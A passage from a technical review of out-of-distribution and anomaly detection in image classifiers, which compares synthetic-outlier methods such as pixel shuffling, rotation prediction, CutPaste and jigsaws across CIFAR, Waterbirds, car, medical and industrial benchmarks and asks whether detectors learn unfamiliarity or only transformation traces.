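So the CIFAR-100 result does depend on shuffling, the technique that failed on Car. The best FPR95 from adding the gradient on CIFAR-100 was 39.23%. The Car and CIFAR-100 results conflict less than they seem to, because the CIFAR-100 figures are averages over images of digits, textures and scenery, none of them near-OOD.

The results behind that average also vary widely between test sets. With SCALE as the score in both cases, FPR95 fell from 51.64% to 6.76% on handwritten digits and from 49.65% to 1.88% on iSUN, a scene collection. On Places365, also a scene collection, it fell only from 56.98% to 54.30%. A network that had learned to look for missing objects should have improved substantially on both scene collections. The way the test images were resized is a more likely explanation, as it was for earlier methods.

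Much of the improvement on CIFAR-100 doesn't depend on finding the object either. Shuffling a random tenth of the pixels gave an FPR95 of 34.15%, compared with 29.90% for the tenth chosen by the gradient. On CIFAR-10, random pixels did slightly better. Shuffling a random fifth of an image's pixels should, like speckling, usually leave the object recognisable. Yet training on these outliers also lowered FPR95 on the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100, from 53.08% to 31.50% with the maximum softmax probability. Shuffling every pixel had not helped with those images in the earlier experiments on noise.

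Regmi suggests that adding the gradient works best when the classifier is accurate, because its gradient is then a better guide to the object. This would explain why the gradient was not the best choice for CIFAR-100, where accuracy is only 76.63%. But it was not the best choice for CelebA or CIFAR-10 either, and ASCOOD's classifiers are most accurate on those two datasets (96.58% and 94.95%). Someone without any OOD images would therefore have trouble using this rule to choose the right kind of outlier.

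The conference version's ImageNet-100 table leaves out NPOS, a method that makes outliers from features instead of images. In the earlier version's full table, NPOS has an FPR95 of 16.84% and an AUROC of 95.93%, both better than ASCOOD's. The conference version also reports ASCOOD's AUROC on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD test, as 83.91%, the highest of any method. The earlier version shows that this figure comes from a variant with an energy loss. The variant behind the 94.02% in the table above scored 81.66%.

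None of this seems to reduce accuracy much. Accuracy rose from 87.85% to 89.61% on Aircraft and from 92.73% to 94.20% on Car, and fell by less than one percentage point on the other datasets.

### What if the network is looking at the lake?

The gradient shows which pixels the network uses, and these may not be the ones that define the class. Suppose a duck covers a fifth of a photograph and each lake pixel affects the logit three times as much as each duck pixel. The largest tenth of the gradient then lies entirely in the lake. ASCOOD is meant to destroy the duck, but it would damage the water instead and train the network to reject an image with the duck intact. Kirby has the same weakness because its map also comes from the classifier, so if the classifier recognises ships by the sea, the map will highlight the sea.

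The Waterbirds dataset is useful for studying this problem. Researchers made it by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the type of bird and the background. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious OOD images are backgrounds with no bird. The table shows FPR95 on these images when different shares of the pixels were shuffled.

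| Share shuffled | Random pixels | High-gradient pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.48% | 13.21% |
| 10% | 24.32% | 14.80% |
| 20% | 30.23% | 20.91% |
| 30% | 32.43% | 28.02% |
| 100% | 45.16% | 45.16% |

Choosing pixels by the gradient worked better than choosing them at random whenever less than 100% of the pixels were shuffled. If the gradient had pointed mainly at the background, it should have done worse than random choice. Results also worsened as more pixels were shuffled, which fits the idea that a good outlier keeps the lake in its background. Collected outliers also support this idea, since photographs of cars, which contain few lakes, gave an FPR95 of 33.26%, nearly three times ASCOOD's 11.37%.

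Still, shuffling a random 5% of the pixels accounts for most of the improvement over the ordinary classifier's 60.41%. This shuffling leaves both the bird and the lake largely visible, so removing the bird can't be the main reason for the improvement.

The network also had some protection against relying on the background. It had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, and its training set included waterbirds on land, whose labels the background would predict wrongly. With a correlation of 1, the background alone would be enough to predict every training label. Because the outlines of the pasted birds are known, researchers could check the mask more directly by measuring how much of it falls inside the outline at the start and end of training. Regmi assumes that the gradient is unreliable at first, which is why α starts high and then falls. Keeping α at 300 throughout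 gave an FPR95 of 17.92%.

Kim and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, even when the background isn't misleading. They replaced Kirby's usual map with SmoothGrad, which, like ASCOOD, uses the gradient at the pixels. SmoothGrad did almost as well on the small CIFAR images, but on the larger photographs of STL-10, AUROC fell from 89.50% to 79.25%, below the 83.35% they got by erasing a random region without filling the hole.

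On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the classifier has to tell grey hair from other colours. Grey hair is correlated with being male, and the OOD images show bald men, so the ideal outlier would show the face without the hair. Shuffling the 5% of pixels with the highest gradients gave an FPR95 of 47.27%, better than the 52.79% for random pixels. But Gaussian noise, which damages the hair, face and background alike, did better still, at 42.62%.

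## On which kinds of images do these methods help, and on which do they fail?

Most of the experiments so far used small photographs of everyday objects. Regmi tested rotation prediction, which trains a network to predict how far a photograph has been rotated, on seven quite different training sets. The table compares it with an ordinary classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability. Each cell gives FPR95, which here is the share of familiar images wrongly rejected, followed by AUROC.

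| Training set | OOD images | Ordinary | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits, textures, scenery | 29.94% / 91.06% | 12.80% / 96.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | Digits, textures, scenery | 57.49% / 78.48% | 35.57% / 88.09% |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds without a bird | 60.41% / 77.18% | 42.06% / 85.32% |
| ImageNet-100 | Nature, textures, mixed photographs | 41.24% / 88.80% | 35.87% / 90.30% |
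| CelebA | Bald men | 56.00% / 82.53% | 52.74% / 83.26% |
| Aircraft | Ten unseen models | 63.79% / 80.53% | 62.04% / 81.98% |
| Car | 46 unseen models | 58.17% / 87.12% | 61.86% / 85.00% |

Rotation prediction improved detection a lot on both CIFAR sets, barely changed it on Aircraft and made it worse on Car. The ordinary classifier's FPR95 on Aircraft varied by nearly six points between runs, so the small improvement there could be due to chance. AUROC on Car varied by only about 0.2 points, so the two-point loss is probably real.

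Three quarters of the improvement in average FPR95 on ImageNet-100 comes from the textures test set, where FPR95 fell from 62.82% to 50.51%. On the other two test sets, average AUROC worsened slightly, from 91.5% to 91.1%. Many textures, like the gravel in the earlier example, have no right way up, which is enough to lower their rotation score.

Regmi's good result on CIFAR-100 is surprising, because Mohseni and colleagues found almost no gain from a similar method on that dataset. Mohseni and colleagues' tests included CIFAR-10 and other photographs of objects, while Regmi used only digits, textures and scenery. This probably explains only part of the difference in results, because the two groups had several test sets in common.

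### When the new object stands the same way up

A new model of car stands on its wheels like every car in the training set, so its orientation is just as easy to recognize. The same is true of a portrait of a bald man, which may be why the method gained so little on CelebA.

A rotation score that is equally high for known and unknown cars makes detection worse when it is combined with the class score. Suppose the class scores of known and unknown cars each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 1.6 apart. AUROC is then 87.1%, about what the ordinary classifier achieved on Car. Adding an unrelated rotation score with the same average for both groups and a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves the gap at 1.6 but makes the scores vary more, so AUROC falls to 84.4%.

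The task is also unlikely to teach the network the features it needs. The wheels and roof are enough to work out a car's orientation, but telling one car model from another may depend on details such as the shape of a headlamp.

The training procedure could be another cause. Regmi trained the CIFAR networks from scratch but started the others from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may already have learned much of what rotation prediction teaches. The Waterbirds result doesn't fit this explanation, since FPR95 fell by 18 points despite the pretraining. Earlier CIFAR experiments also suggest that the choice of OOD images matters. Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation head greatly reduced a CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 on house numbers but hardly changed it on CIFAR-100, although the network and its training were the same.

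The maximum softmax probability is also an easy baseline to beat. On Aircraft, the energy score of an ordinary classifier reached 51.22% and 85.80%, much better than rotation prediction, without any change to training. On Car, ReAct, a score that limits unusually large activations, reached 45.46% and 88.89%. On CIFAR-100, however, no score that Regmi applied to the ordinary classifier came within 14 points of rotation prediction's FPR95, and even training with collected outliers gave only 46.82%.

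### A benchmark that separates near from far

In Regmi's table, the training set and the difficulty of the OOD images change at the same time. The CIFAR rows above contain only far-OOD images, whereas unseen aircraft and cars are clearly near-OOD. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem by pairing every training set with both near-OOD and far-OOD tests.

The largest version of the benchmark uses all thousand ImageNet classes. Its near-OOD sets include SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the full ImageNet collection, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on every dataset, so a high average on CIFAR is weak evidence of how well a method will do on other datasets.

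They also report that data augmentation, which keeps the original labels, helps detection even in what they call full-spectrum tests, where the familiar images include some with a changed appearance. All current methods still struggle with those tests. RegMixup, one of the augmentations they list, did not improve detection when Xiong and colleagues tested it on ImageNet classes.

In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues use real outliers to tune the settings of even those methods that train without them. The tuning set is a small number of OOD images from categories that don't appear in the test. For CIFAR, it contains 1,000 photographs from 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet. This is fairer than tuning on the test images, but someone who has no outliers couldn't do it.

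### A new disease or a different kind of scan

Medical images show the same divide between near and far OOD images. *Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers on ten medical collections, including skin lesions, blood cells, colon tissue and CT scans of organs, and tested each on two kinds of OOD image. These were modality shifts, where the classifier gets a different kind of picture, such as a chest X-ray given to a skin classifier, and novel classes, where the kind of picture is the same but the condition or cell type is unseen.

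Each pixel-space outlier is an image altered in one of two ways, chosen at random. The first applies a very strong version of AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the image, then cuts the result into 16 patches and shuffles them. The second is a random convolution, which replaces each pixel with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a square around it. The square is 9 to 19 pixels wide. At 19 pixels, it covers 35% of a 32×32 image but only 0.7% of a 224×224 one, so the same setting destroys the layout of a small image but blurs only the finer structure of a large one.

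Narayanaswamy and colleagues used VOS to generate feature-space outliers. VOS fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and draws unlikely features from it. Their own method draws unlikely features in the same way, but it treats them as familiar and uses altered images as the outliers. It trains the network to give the unlikely features low energy and the altered images high energy.

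The averages below come from the individual AUROC scores on the ten collections. The third row uses pixel-space outliers similar to those of Sinha and colleagues, and the fourth adds mildly altered images as extra familiar examples.

| Training | Modality shift | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic outliers (Generalized ODIN) | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Feature-space outliers (VOS) | 67.6% | 58.0% |
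| Pixel-space outliers | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| Pixel-space outliers, altered images as familiar | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Pixel-space outliers, unlikely features as familiar | 98.5% | 86.5% |

Pixel-space outliers beat VOS at detecting modality shifts on nine of the ten collections, but at detecting novel classes on only three. Shuffling patches or applying a large random filter changes the whole image, much as replacing a skin photograph with an X-ray does, whereas a new disease may change only the border or colour of a lesion. On one collection of colon tissue, the network trained with pixel-space outliers had an AUROC of 37.4% for unseen tissue classes, so it usually scored them as more familiar than the classes it was trained on.

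Altered images don't always work for modality shifts either. A network trained on images of kidney cells and pixel-space outliers scored 99–100% on pictures of blood, colon tissue and skin, but only 13.7% on retinal scans. The full method raised the retinal score to 77.6%.

The full method is less successful with novel classes in skin images than the last row of the table suggests. Its 83.1% average on skin images combines three tests. Two use skin without a lesion, on which it scored 81.55% and 93.90%. The third uses three lesion types left out of training, one of them a cancer, squamous cell carcinoma. On these it scored 74.00%, slightly below the 75.04% of VOS. The classes left out of the colon-tissue training set were easier, at 94.06%, but they included mucus and empty background, which look quite unlike most tissue.

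Narayanaswamy and colleagues also trained a network on breast-tissue slides from four hospitals, treated slides from a fifth as OOD, and reported better detection than the competing methods. Whether this is an improvement depends on the user, because a clinic that wants a diagnosis would count rejecting a tumour slide from another hospital as a false alarm.

### A scratch on a bottle

In industrial inspection, an outlier is usually an image of a familiar object with a small defect. MVTec AD, a standard test collection, contains fifteen kinds of product and material, including bottles, screws and carpet. The detector trains only on normal examples, and nearly all of a defective bottle looks the same as a normal one.

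CutPaste (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) imitates such defects by copying a piece of an image and pasting it elsewhere in the same image. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) compares it with other ways of making anomalies. In that paper's version, the piece is a square 10% to 50% as wide as the image, so it covers 1% to 25% of the image.

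The experiments varied only the artificial anomalies and kept the rest of the method fixed. All the networks were trained to resist adversarial changes, which lowers AUROC on ordinary images, so these scores are best compared with one another. In the tests on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), one class is normal and all the others are anomalies.

| Normal images | No artificial anomalies | CutPaste | Rotation | Mixed transformations |
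|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 57.6% | 86.2% | 61.4% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet | 72.8% | 67.5% | 82.7% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 69.4% | 82.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.4% | 86.3% | 89.5% | 93.1% |

CutPaste raised AUROC by almost 29 points on industrial products but lowered it on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Rotation helped with everyday objects but added less than four points on products. A displaced patch trains the network to look for local disturbances, such as a scratch on a bottle. This doesn't help when the outlier is an intact cat, which has no such disturbance. Rotation trains the network to recognize how whole objects are arranged, which separates cats from trucks but not a scratched bottle from a clean one.

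CSI, which uses rotated copies as negatives, shows the same limit. The next table compares it with Mirzaei and colleagues' mixed transformations after ordinary training. The two methods also use different losses, so the choice of transformation may not explain the whole difference.

| Normal images | CSI with rotation | Mixed transformations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet, thirty classes | 91.6% | 92.7% |
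| MVTec AD, products and materials | 63.8% | 95.2% |
| VisA, products | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| DAGM, industrial surfaces | 74.5% | 90.8% |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 71.2% | 83.4% |

Pseudo-outliers aren't necessarily the best tool for inspection. PatchCore, which uses features from a network pretrained on a large image collection, averaged 99.1% on MVTec AD. Mirzaei and colleagues' adversarially trained method did little better than chance on pills (57.7%) and carpet (60.7%), even on unattacked images. Their main concern, though, was resistance to adversarial attack, which reduced their method's average to 75.1% and PatchCore's to 7.2%.

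### Altering an image until it stops looking normal

Mirzaei and colleagues apply at least two transformations to each normal image, in random order, and then check whether the result still looks normal. The transformations include 2×2 jigsaws, CutPaste, rotation, strong blur, noise, mixup, CutMix and extreme cropping, which keeps only the central 40–60% of the image.

This check uses a separate network trained to identify transformations, and a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to that network's features for the normal training images. An altered image's p-value is the share of normal images that are at least as unlikely under this mixture as the altered image. If 30 of 1,000 normal images are that unlikely, the p-value is 0.03, which is below the limit of 0.05, so the altered image counts as an anomaly. If 200 are, the p-value is 0.20 and the image is altered further.

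Without the check, AUROC fell from 89.1% to 76.0% on MVTec AD, ten points below CutPaste alone, and to 78.6% on CIFAR-10, the same as with no artificial anomalies. Variety alone was not enough, and many of the images the check rejected may have been harmless variations, such as a rotated screw. The mixup setting would also produce many nearly unchanged images. Mirzaei and colleagues say that drawing the blending weight from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution gives stronger blends, but 81% of such blends are at least 90% one image.

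On VisA, another collection of products, AUROC was lower with the check (75.2%) than without it (78.4%). The network behind the check may have performed poorly on these images. When Mirzaei and colleagues used it by itself as an anomaly detector, it scored 64.9% on VisA, its lowest result on any of the ten datasets.

### Matching the alteration to the anomaly

In the successful cases, the alteration and the real anomaly affect the same level of structure. Rotation changes the arrangement of a whole object and helps most when the OOD images show something entirely different. CutPaste disturbs a small region, as a defect does. A 16-patch jigsaw or a large random filter changes the whole picture, as switching to a different kind of scan does. None of these alterations closely resembles the difference between two car models.

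The altered images also need to stay close to the normal ones. Mirzaei and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance from the normal images to their own anomalies and to those of three methods that use image-generating networks. The method with the closest anomalies produced the best of the four detectors on three datasets and came within half a point of the best on CIFAR-10. Dream-OOD, one of the generators, scored 87.3% on ImageNet, better than the mixed transformations, but only 68.6% on MVTec AD, where its images were much further from the real products.

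Closeness can't be enough, though. CutPaste made detection worse on ImageNet, even though a photograph of a dog with a displaced patch is presumably very close to an ordinary one.

One of Regmi's results doesn't fit the matching rule. Mixture Outlier Exposure, which blends training images with collected outliers, lowered FPR95 on Car from 58.17% to 42.04% when the outliers were photographs of scenery. Scenery contains nothing like the details that distinguish car models. The same setup raised FPR95 on Aircraft to 70.61%, although that figure varied by 12 points between runs.

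A more direct test of the rule would be to swap the headlamps or grilles of two known car models photographed from the same angle. The resulting images would show upright, intact cars that no manufacturer makes. If matching the level of structure is what matters, these images should help with unseen car models more than rotated cars do.

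## Does the detector learn unfamiliarity or only the transformation?

A network trained to reject jigsaws of trucks might learn how a truck's parts fit together, which could help it reject a tractor. Or it might learn to detect the seams between the pieces, which doesn't help with tractors. In both cases it would reject new jigsaws almost perfectly.

### Four test sets

Suppose the network is trained to classify images into ten classes, including trucks, and to reject 2×2 jigsaws. Four kinds of test image would help show whether it has learned to detect unfamiliarity or only the jigsaw transformation.

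| Test images | Example | If it learned unfamiliarity | If it learned only the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, same transformation | Truck cut into a jigsaw | Rejects | Rejects |
| Known class, another transformation | Truck warped beyond recognition | Rejects | Accepts |
| Known class, mild alteration | Truck with two thin lines drawn across it | Accepts | Rejects |
| New class, untouched | Tractor | Rejects | Accepts |

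The jigsawed truck is the easiest case to test, but it is the only one that can't show whether a network has learned to detect unfamiliarity or only the jigsaw transformation. The warped truck is useful because warping damages the object as badly as a jigsaw does but leaves no straight seams. The lined truck is also useful because it has something like a seam but the object is intact. A slightly blurred truck would be less informative because either kind of network might accept it.

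A real network can fall in between. It might reject more tractors than an ordinary classifier does and also reject the lined truck, so every result needs to be compared with an ordinary classifier's.

### What the loss leaves open

Outlier exposure constrains the network's output only where training images or outliers occur. It trains the network to give all classes equal probability on jigsawed trucks, but doesn't constrain its output on the warped truck, the lined truck or the tractor. A network that rejects anything with seams therefore reaches the same minimum loss as one that rejects anything with misplaced parts, although they give opposite answers for all three images.

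Whether a network learns to recognise unfamiliar layouts or only the seams of a jigsaw depends on which is easier to learn. In a 32×32 image cut into a 2×2 jigsaw, 64 pairs of neighbouring pixels lie across the seams. If neighbouring pixels differ in brightness by 0.05 on average within a photograph and by 0.20 across a seam, the network can recognise a jigsaw by subtracting neighbouring pixels. To learn the layout of a truck, it has to detect wheels and cabs and compare their positions, and it has to do the same for nine other classes.

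Once the network uses the seams to give every jigsaw a probability of 0.10 for each of ten classes, the outlier term has zero gradient with respect to the logits, so the network learns nothing more from it. Sinha and colleagues' discriminator may have reached a similar point, since it recognised jigsaws very well but hardly improved on CIFAR-100.

Learning the layout might not be enough either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far an image's features lay from those of the known classes had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs. Training on jigsaws of cats might not teach it such a feature, because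 a dog's head, legs and tail are in much the same places as a cat's.

### Hiding the traces of an alteration

Making outliers whose fine detail matches that of the training data can discourage the shortcut. Hendrycks and colleagues found this important in their experiments with text. They warn that without preprocessing, a network may learn easy cues that reveal which inputs are outliers, which makes the detector weaker. For one model that processed text letter by letter, they converted the outlier text to lower case and removed characters that never occurred in the training text, because a capital letter alone could otherwise have identified an outlier.

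*Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (Schlüter, Tan and colleagues, 2021) uses Poisson image editing to hide the border of a patch pasted into a picture. Poisson editing preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the patch and adjusts their overall level to fit the surroundings. For example, a row of pixels with brightness 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 might be cut from an area of brightness 0.7 and pasted into an area of brightness 0.2. Ordinary pasting leaves a jump of 0.5 at each end of the row. Poisson editing changes the row to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which removes the jumps but keeps the bump of 0.1 in the middle.

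A detector trained on these patches reached an AUROC of 97.2% on MVTec AD, whose real manufacturing defects it had never seen. Schlüter and colleagues report that this beat all earlier methods that used no additional datasets. This result is good evidence that artificial defects can teach a network to find real ones, but weaker evidence about the effect of patch borders, because the earlier methods differed in other ways too.

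A quarter turn of a square image needs no such repair, because neighbouring pixels stay next to each other and no seams or smears appear. This may be one reason rotation did so well in several of the earlier experiments. But a network could still recognise many rotated photographs from a bright strip of sky along one side. That cue would not help it detect a tractor as unfamiliar, because a tractor photographed outdoors has the sky in the usual place.

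### Noise, variety and closeness

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using training images with added noise as outliers. The classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. They give no figures, but this is what we would expect if the detector learned only the transformation.

They had more success with varied photographs. They exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from 10, 30 or 50 of CIFAR-100's classes and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where chance was about 17%. It was 78.5% with 10 classes and 85.1% with 30, but only 85.3% with 50. A CIFAR-100 classifier that used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly improved.

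The number of images mattered less. Using only 50,000 photographs from the huge web collection made a negligible difference. This is discouraging for a method with one transformation, because code can produce unlimited jigsaws, but they are all the same kind of outlier.

The outliers didn't have to resemble the test images. Training a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers made it much better at rejecting computer icons such as emojis. Its FPR95, here the share of familiar images wrongly rejected, fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. It was more useful for the outliers to be close to the training data. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the most difficult outliers, the detector got better at detecting the most difficult anomalies but slightly worse at detecting noise.

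Generating outliers near the classifier's decision boundary didn't guarantee better detection either. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains a GAN to do this. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 88.1% to 89.6%, but FPR95 worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. Further training the same network with real outliers brought AUROC to 97.2% and FPR95 to 11.8%. The GAN method was originally tuned separately for each test set. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately didn't do this, so their comparison is stricter than the original one.

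### An airplane turned on its side

A detector that has learned only about objects should give an image of a truck the same score after a harmless change to the image. Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou built test sets to check this in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They altered the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30 with quarter turns, mirroring, mild cropping, colour changes and nineteen corruptions at five severities. Altered images of known classes still count as familiar in these test sets.

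They tried four published detectors on a small part of this benchmark. CIFAR-10's airplanes were the familiar class, the other nine classes were the outliers, and the only alteration was rotating the airplanes by 90 degrees. If the new test contains equal numbers of upright and rotated airplanes, as the definition of the test sets implies, its AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups. The last column uses this to calculate the AUROC for the rotated airplanes alone.

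| Detector | Upright airplanes | Upright and rotated | Rotated only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 89.82% | 52.12% | 14.4% |
| DN2 | 83.06% | 66.28% | 49.5% |
| PANDA | 87.45% | 75.99% | 64.5% |
| FITYMI | 99.23% | 94.64% | 90.1% |

CSI, which learns to push an image's features away from those of its rotated copies, lost by far the most. By this calculation, it rated a rotated airplane as more familiar than an upright bird, ship or truck only 14% of the time.

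CSI almost inevitably gives a rotated airplane a low score, because it compares each of four rotated copies of an image with training images turned by the same angle. If the airplane has already been rotated by 90 degrees, all four copies are a quarter turn away from the images they are compared with. The rotation head also assigns each copy to the wrong angle, which lowers the other half of the score.

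Training on rotated images isn't the whole cause. DN2 compares an image's pretrained features with those of the nearest normal images and doesn't use rotated copies as outliers, yet it lost 17 points. Other pretrained networks also did worse on the full set of harmless changes. For a large ResNet on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 89.46% to 68.40% with the rotations and other mild changes, and to 70.50% with the corruptions. A large vision transformer fell only from 99.31% to 93.88% and 92.61%. (Some of the corruptions are severe enough to hide the object, so not all of these errors are false alarms that a user would object to.)

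Khazaie and colleagues doubt that training on harmless changes would solve the problem, because the number of possible changes is endless. They instead rescale each image's features to length 1 before measuring distances. For the large ResNet, this raised AUROC on the mild changes from 68.40% to 90.86%. They call the four-detector comparison a proof of concept, and tests on more classes and transformations would be needed to show how general CSI's failure is.

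The same sensitivity can help when the altered image really is an outlier. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for the rotation, shift, scaling and shear that gave a house number the lowest outlier score from a CIFAR-10 detector. The AUROC of outlier exposure fell from 99.7% to 75.1%, while CSI's fell only from 99.8% to 94.0%. Rotating a house number tends to raise its outlier score under CSI, so rotation was less useful in the search.

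CSI also did better than outlier exposure, at 89.3% compared with 62.0%, when Yoon and colleagues used a GAN to generate new images of house numbers and searched among those. CSI's sensitivity to rotation presumably explains little of that result. On generated celebrity portraits, outlier exposure did better, at 73.6% compared with 48.4% for CSI.

### How a resizing method changed the results

A network can also learn unintended traces of how the outliers were made. In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) generated outliers for CIFAR-100 with the image generator Stable Diffusion and shrank them to the size of the training images. They compared nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels and tends to leave jagged edges, with bilinear resizing, which averages neighbouring pixels and gives smoother edges.

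The table shows FPR95 averaged over five OOD test sets. The upper rows use an earlier method of generating outliers, and the lower rows use the paper's own.

| Outliers | Resizing in training | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | Nearest-neighbour | 48.8% |
| Earlier method | Bilinear | 33.5% |
| New method | Bilinear | 18.6% |
| New method | Either, chosen at random | 12.8% |

Changing the resizing method lowered FPR95 by 15.3 points, slightly more than the 14.9 points from replacing the whole procedure for generating outliers. Doorenbos and colleagues found that results were poor when training and testing used different resizing methods, and concluded that such detectors rely more on low-level statistics than on what an image shows.

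To counter this, they choose between the resizing methods at random during training, so that neither reliably indicates an outlier. But this may only partly remove the bias. CIFAR-100 photographs are already 32 pixels square and need no resizing, whereas most of the OOD test images had to be shrunk. A network that learned to recognise both kinds of resizing would do well on this test without learning anything more about objects. None of the five test sets came from CIFAR-10, where recognising resizing would not help.

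Transformed training images avoid this trace because outliers and originals have the same history. But the transformations leave their own traces, and the remedy could be adapted to them. A network trained on jigsaws could also be trained on ordinary trucks with lines drawn across them, labelled as trucks, so that a line alone no longer identifies an outlier. Narayanaswamy and colleagues did something similar by treating mildly altered medical images as familiar. Their detector got better at detecting unseen classes but worse at detecting entirely different kinds of scan. One would expect this if the network had been relying partly on signs of alteration.

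### Gains that depend on resemblance

Researchers who know what their test anomalies look like can choose a transformation that resembles them. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) argue in *Data Augmentation Is a Hyperparameter* that cherry-picked transformations create an "illusion of success" in anomaly detection without labels. They describe it as the first meta-analysis of how the choice of transformation affects such detectors.

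*End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023) follows up on that result. It reports that the transformation and its settings, such as the amount of blur, had a "tremendous impact" on accuracy. Its explanation is that these methods work well when the artificial anomalies resemble the real ones, which fits Mirzaei and colleagues' results with pasted patches and rotation.

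As a remedy, the follow-up tunes the transformation on a pool of unlabelled images that contains some real anomalies. The method alternates between training the detector and adjusting settings such as the rotation angle or the size of the covered patch. It adjusts them so that the features of the normal images and their altered copies, taken together, come closer to those of the pool. The normal images should already match the pool's normal images, so any remaining mismatch comes mostly from the anomalies. The researchers report significant gains across 41 detection tasks over methods with fixed or manually chosen settings.

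An earlier tool, which Yoo describes in *DSV*, also estimates how well a transformation matches the real anomalies. It compares trained detectors, so it requires training one for every setting first.

The follow-up found suitable settings for different types of anomaly even when the normal images were the same. This points to a limit on rules that use only the training images. If scratches and missing parts call for different transformations, a rule based only on images of intact bottles would still select the same one for both. Mohseni and colleagues' selection on validation loss has this limitation, although in their test it performed almost as well as selection on real outliers.

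A detector can still be useful if it depends on real anomalies resembling its pseudo-outliers. A factory whose defects are mostly scratches, for example, can benefit from a network that has learned to find small local disturbances. But that network has learned only one kind of unfamiliarity, so its score on scratches is a poor guide to how well it would detect a bottle with a new shape.

### The cost under covariate shift

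Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach of detecting outliers with a classifier's uncertainty or features is flawed. A classifier's uncertainty measures how unclear it is which known class fits an image, not whether the image belongs to any of them.

They limited detectors based on ImageNet networks to the combinations of features that best separated familiar images from one set of outliers. This raised AUROC on that set by more than ten points on average. With one vision transformer, however, the combinations chosen for one set made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. If the useful features differ this much between outliers, we can't expect pseudo-outliers to teach a network all of them.

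They also tested outlier exposure by training one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with TIN-597, a collection of real photographs, as outliers. Exposure improved detection on most tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On images with a covariate shift, where the class is the same but the appearance has changed, accuracy fell by more than 10%.

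In theory, the uniform target shouldn't change which class ranks first, so the loss of accuracy must come from how a finite network learns. A network that has learned to be unsure about many kinds of unusual images may no longer distinguish the classes well when a familiar object looks unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight of the outlier loss so that it had a negligible effect on accuracy, but that was accuracy on ordinary images.

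These were real outliers, so the 10% figure doesn't directly apply to altered training images. There is reason to expect a larger loss with those, since a blurred truck used as an outlier is nearly identical to a blurred truck in the test. But the earlier results are mixed. Techapanurak and colleagues lost some accuracy on clean photographs when they rejected corrupted ones, while rejecting images with rotated patches made Qin and colleagues' network slightly more accurate on degraded photographs.

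The finding about false alarms probably generalizes better than the finding about lost accuracy. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' network rejected most of the PACS dogs. Whether it could still have ranked "dog" first made little difference to a user who wanted them identified.

Li and colleagues also trained a network with an extra class for outliers. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training outliers were cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an extra class is effective only if the outliers in training resemble those in use. This is an extreme case, though, because it used only two classes of outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues' results suggest that thirty classes would have done better.

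### Replies from the defenders

The most direct reply is to use many transformations. A network can easily learn to detect one kind of seam, but if the outliers also include warped, blurred and rotated images, it has to learn a separate trace for each or find a feature they share. That feature might be damage to the object, but it might also be a software artifact, such as the slight loss of sharpness whenever an image is resampled, and adding more transformations with the same artifact wouldn't help.

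*A Comprehensive Augmentation Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2023) follows this strategy for industrial defects. It applies different alterations selectively, includes some that stay near the normal images, and splits the training of two-stage detectors to reduce overfitting. The need for split training suggests that variety alone doesn't remove the problem. Similarly, Mirzaei and colleagues' mixed transformations worked much less well without a check that each altered image no longer looked normal.

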